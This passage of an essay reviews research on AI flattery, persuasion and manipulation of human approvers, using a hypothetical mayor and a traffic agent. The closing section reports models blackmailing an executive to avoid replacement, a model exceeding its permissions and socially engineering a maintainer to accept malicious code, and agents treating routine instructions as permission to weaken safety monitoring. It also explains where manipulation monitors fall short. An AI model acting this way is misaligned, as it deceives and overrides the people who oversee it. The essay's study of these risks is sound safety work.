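| Crowdworkers picking the more helpful answer | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Visitors voting on Chatbot Arena, a public website | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

People preferred agreement only slightly, and often when the user was right. The groups differed most when the user was wrong. For mistaken moral claims, the preference for agreement was 23 points on Chatbot Arena, while the annotators in five countries slightly preferred disagreement. This is encouraging because it suggests that a designer can reduce flattery by carefully choosing who approves and what they are asked, since picking a favourite on a website is a different task from judging a response.

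Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a larger effect after training. In their tests of 14 models, placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. An agent with a detailed model of the mayor may therefore be more likely to tell her what she already thinks.

Asking the mayor whether she is happy with the agent wouldn't reveal the problem. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) summarises experiments in which people rated flattering answers as better, trusted the flattering models more and considered them less biased. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for or against it. The people whose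 model promoted the conspiracy found the model more informative and came away with more trust in AI.

### How far can an AI move someone in one conversation?

A model in training learns by trial and error what pleases its raters, but a capable agent could deliberately try to change an approver's mind. Recent experiments have measured how well AI persuades people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, members of the public rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated their agreement again. A typical conversation in the first experiment lasted 14 minutes.

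The human persuaders had a good chance to do well. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the policies, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Some later got about eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed what the AI would have written in their place.

| Persuader | Average shift in points, compared with a neutral chat |
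|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to the different groups of humans. In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI increased it by 21 pence.

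The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. It sent about 294 words at a time, almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI's messages to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

Given this result, a designer could limit the agent to one short message per request, which would probably remove much of its advantage over a human adviser with little downside. The true sentence about no car ever having failed to start shows that a short message could still mislead the mayor.

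She also can't be relied on to notice when claims are false. In these experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were wrong was almost unrelated to whether people felt that their partner had lied or made things up. Telling the AI to give only accurate information does help. Costello and colleagues found that this instruction made the model much worse at promoting conspiracy theories. But conspiracy theories are hard to support with facts, whereas many accurate facts favour stopping every car, such as the number of people who die on the roads.

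Among people whom Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This doesn't help if the mayor signs the same afternoon, but it does support a waiting period before her approval of something irreversible takes effect, during which the agent may not contact her. The follow-up came too late to show whether a week would be enough.

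### Eight weeks of quiet influence

The agent could also influence the mayor gradually, through a year of briefings she has already approved. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) ran the closest real test of this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned 3,160 people who had already used their chatbot for a month to one of two versions. For the next eight weeks, one version argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever it could raise the subject without arousing suspicion. The other was an ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of its users had one conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to persuade them.

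| Type of persuasion | Shift in standard deviations | Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly payment |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

The 1-point shift in support is too small to distinguish from zero. The hidden persuasion failed mainly because basic income rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the people in that group had seen any mention of it. Velez and colleagues then added economic news and suggested topics to the chatbot's home page, but 40% still never saw a mention of basic income. Even if the whole effect came from the other 60%, it would be only about 0.06 standard deviations for them, a sixth of the effect of the open conversation.

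In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that the AI persuasion found in studies has not appeared in the real world. People can ignore a chatbot that brings up politics, and most never start a political conversation with one.

A request for approval, by contrast, always raises the subject, and the approver has to read it and answer. Velez and colleagues ran a smaller test that is closer to this situation. They paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which secretly gave some of them a favourable view of it and the others a balanced one. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, five times as much as the eight weeks of hidden persuasion, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later. So a hidden slant can work quite well when the conversation is certain to happen, as it is when a mayor gets a traffic briefing every morning.

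### Can a monitor recognise the dangerous messages?

A monitor could look for guilt trips, threats and similar tactics in an agent's messages. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such tactics predict an AI's influence. Its nine studies involved 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India, who made choices about public policy, investments or food supplements. Some talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics. Others talked to the same model with the same kind of goal but no such instructions, and a third group read one-sided cards.

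In the policy conversations, the model used at least one manipulative tactic in 30.3% of its replies when instructed to, and in 8.8% otherwise. Yet the two versions usually had about the same effect on people. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with smaller changes of mind, and attacks on other groups with larger ones, but the model may have used fear and guilt when someone was already resisting. Compared with the cards, the AI was most effective on investments and least effective on supplements, so a good result for road plans may be weak evidence about a hospital budget.

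*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem et al., 2026) found the same gap between tactics and effects when 1,035 people asked a chatbot for everyday advice. Some of the chatbots had a hidden aim, such as making the user more dependent on them. Shen and colleagues scored the conversations with four existing methods for detecting manipulation or measuring persuasion, and the scores didn't track how far people's beliefs moved.

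They then asked language models to predict the movement directly. The predictions had a correlation of 0.3 to 0.5 with the real changes, so they accounted for at most a quarter of the variation between people. Some models consistently predicted too much change and others too little. A guard that warns the mayor about dangerous messages would need better predictions than these, and so would the agent to choose the most effective message.

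A monitor that counts manipulative tactics is still worth having, because an official who approves a plan out of guilt has grounds for complaint even if most people would have resisted the tactic. But a low count doesn't show that a message is harmless.

### Threats, tricks and assumed permission

In tests that Anthropic published in 2025, models from several developers sometimes blackmailed an executive at an invented company to avoid being replaced. The UK AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) describes a more recent case with a real approver. In the summer of 2026, a model working on a cybersecurity challenge went beyond what it was allowed to do. Among other things, it used social engineering, which means exploiting people's trust, to try to get malicious code into an open-source project. It tried to persuade the project's human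 maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, to approve the code, a small-scale example of plan D. The incident shows that a current model can treat a person's approval as one more obstacle in a technical task, though not how common such behaviour is.

An agent can also skip the approver by deciding that it already has permission. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring.

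Anthropic's classifier makes a similar mistake. In most of the dangerous actions it missed, it identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had approved the action. For example, it treated a user's request that the agent "clean up" a proposed code change as consent to a forced update, which can erase earlier work. In other cases, it treated approval of one action as approval of similar actions later. Anthropic writes that the classifier finds "approval-shaped evidence" without checking whether that evidence covers everything the action would do. Changes to the classifier's instructions haven't solved this without unacceptable drawbacks.

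Under the instructions, anything the agent chooses by itself already counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question rather than permission. But somebody still has to decide how much a short instruction covers. People who work together decide this from habit and shared knowledge, and they sometimes get it wrong too.

The problem gets worse when one agent gives work to another. The second agent receives its task where a user's message would normally appear, so everything it does looks as if a person had asked for it. Anthropic therefore has the classifier check each task at the handoff, while it is still possible to tell that the idea came from the agent and not the user.
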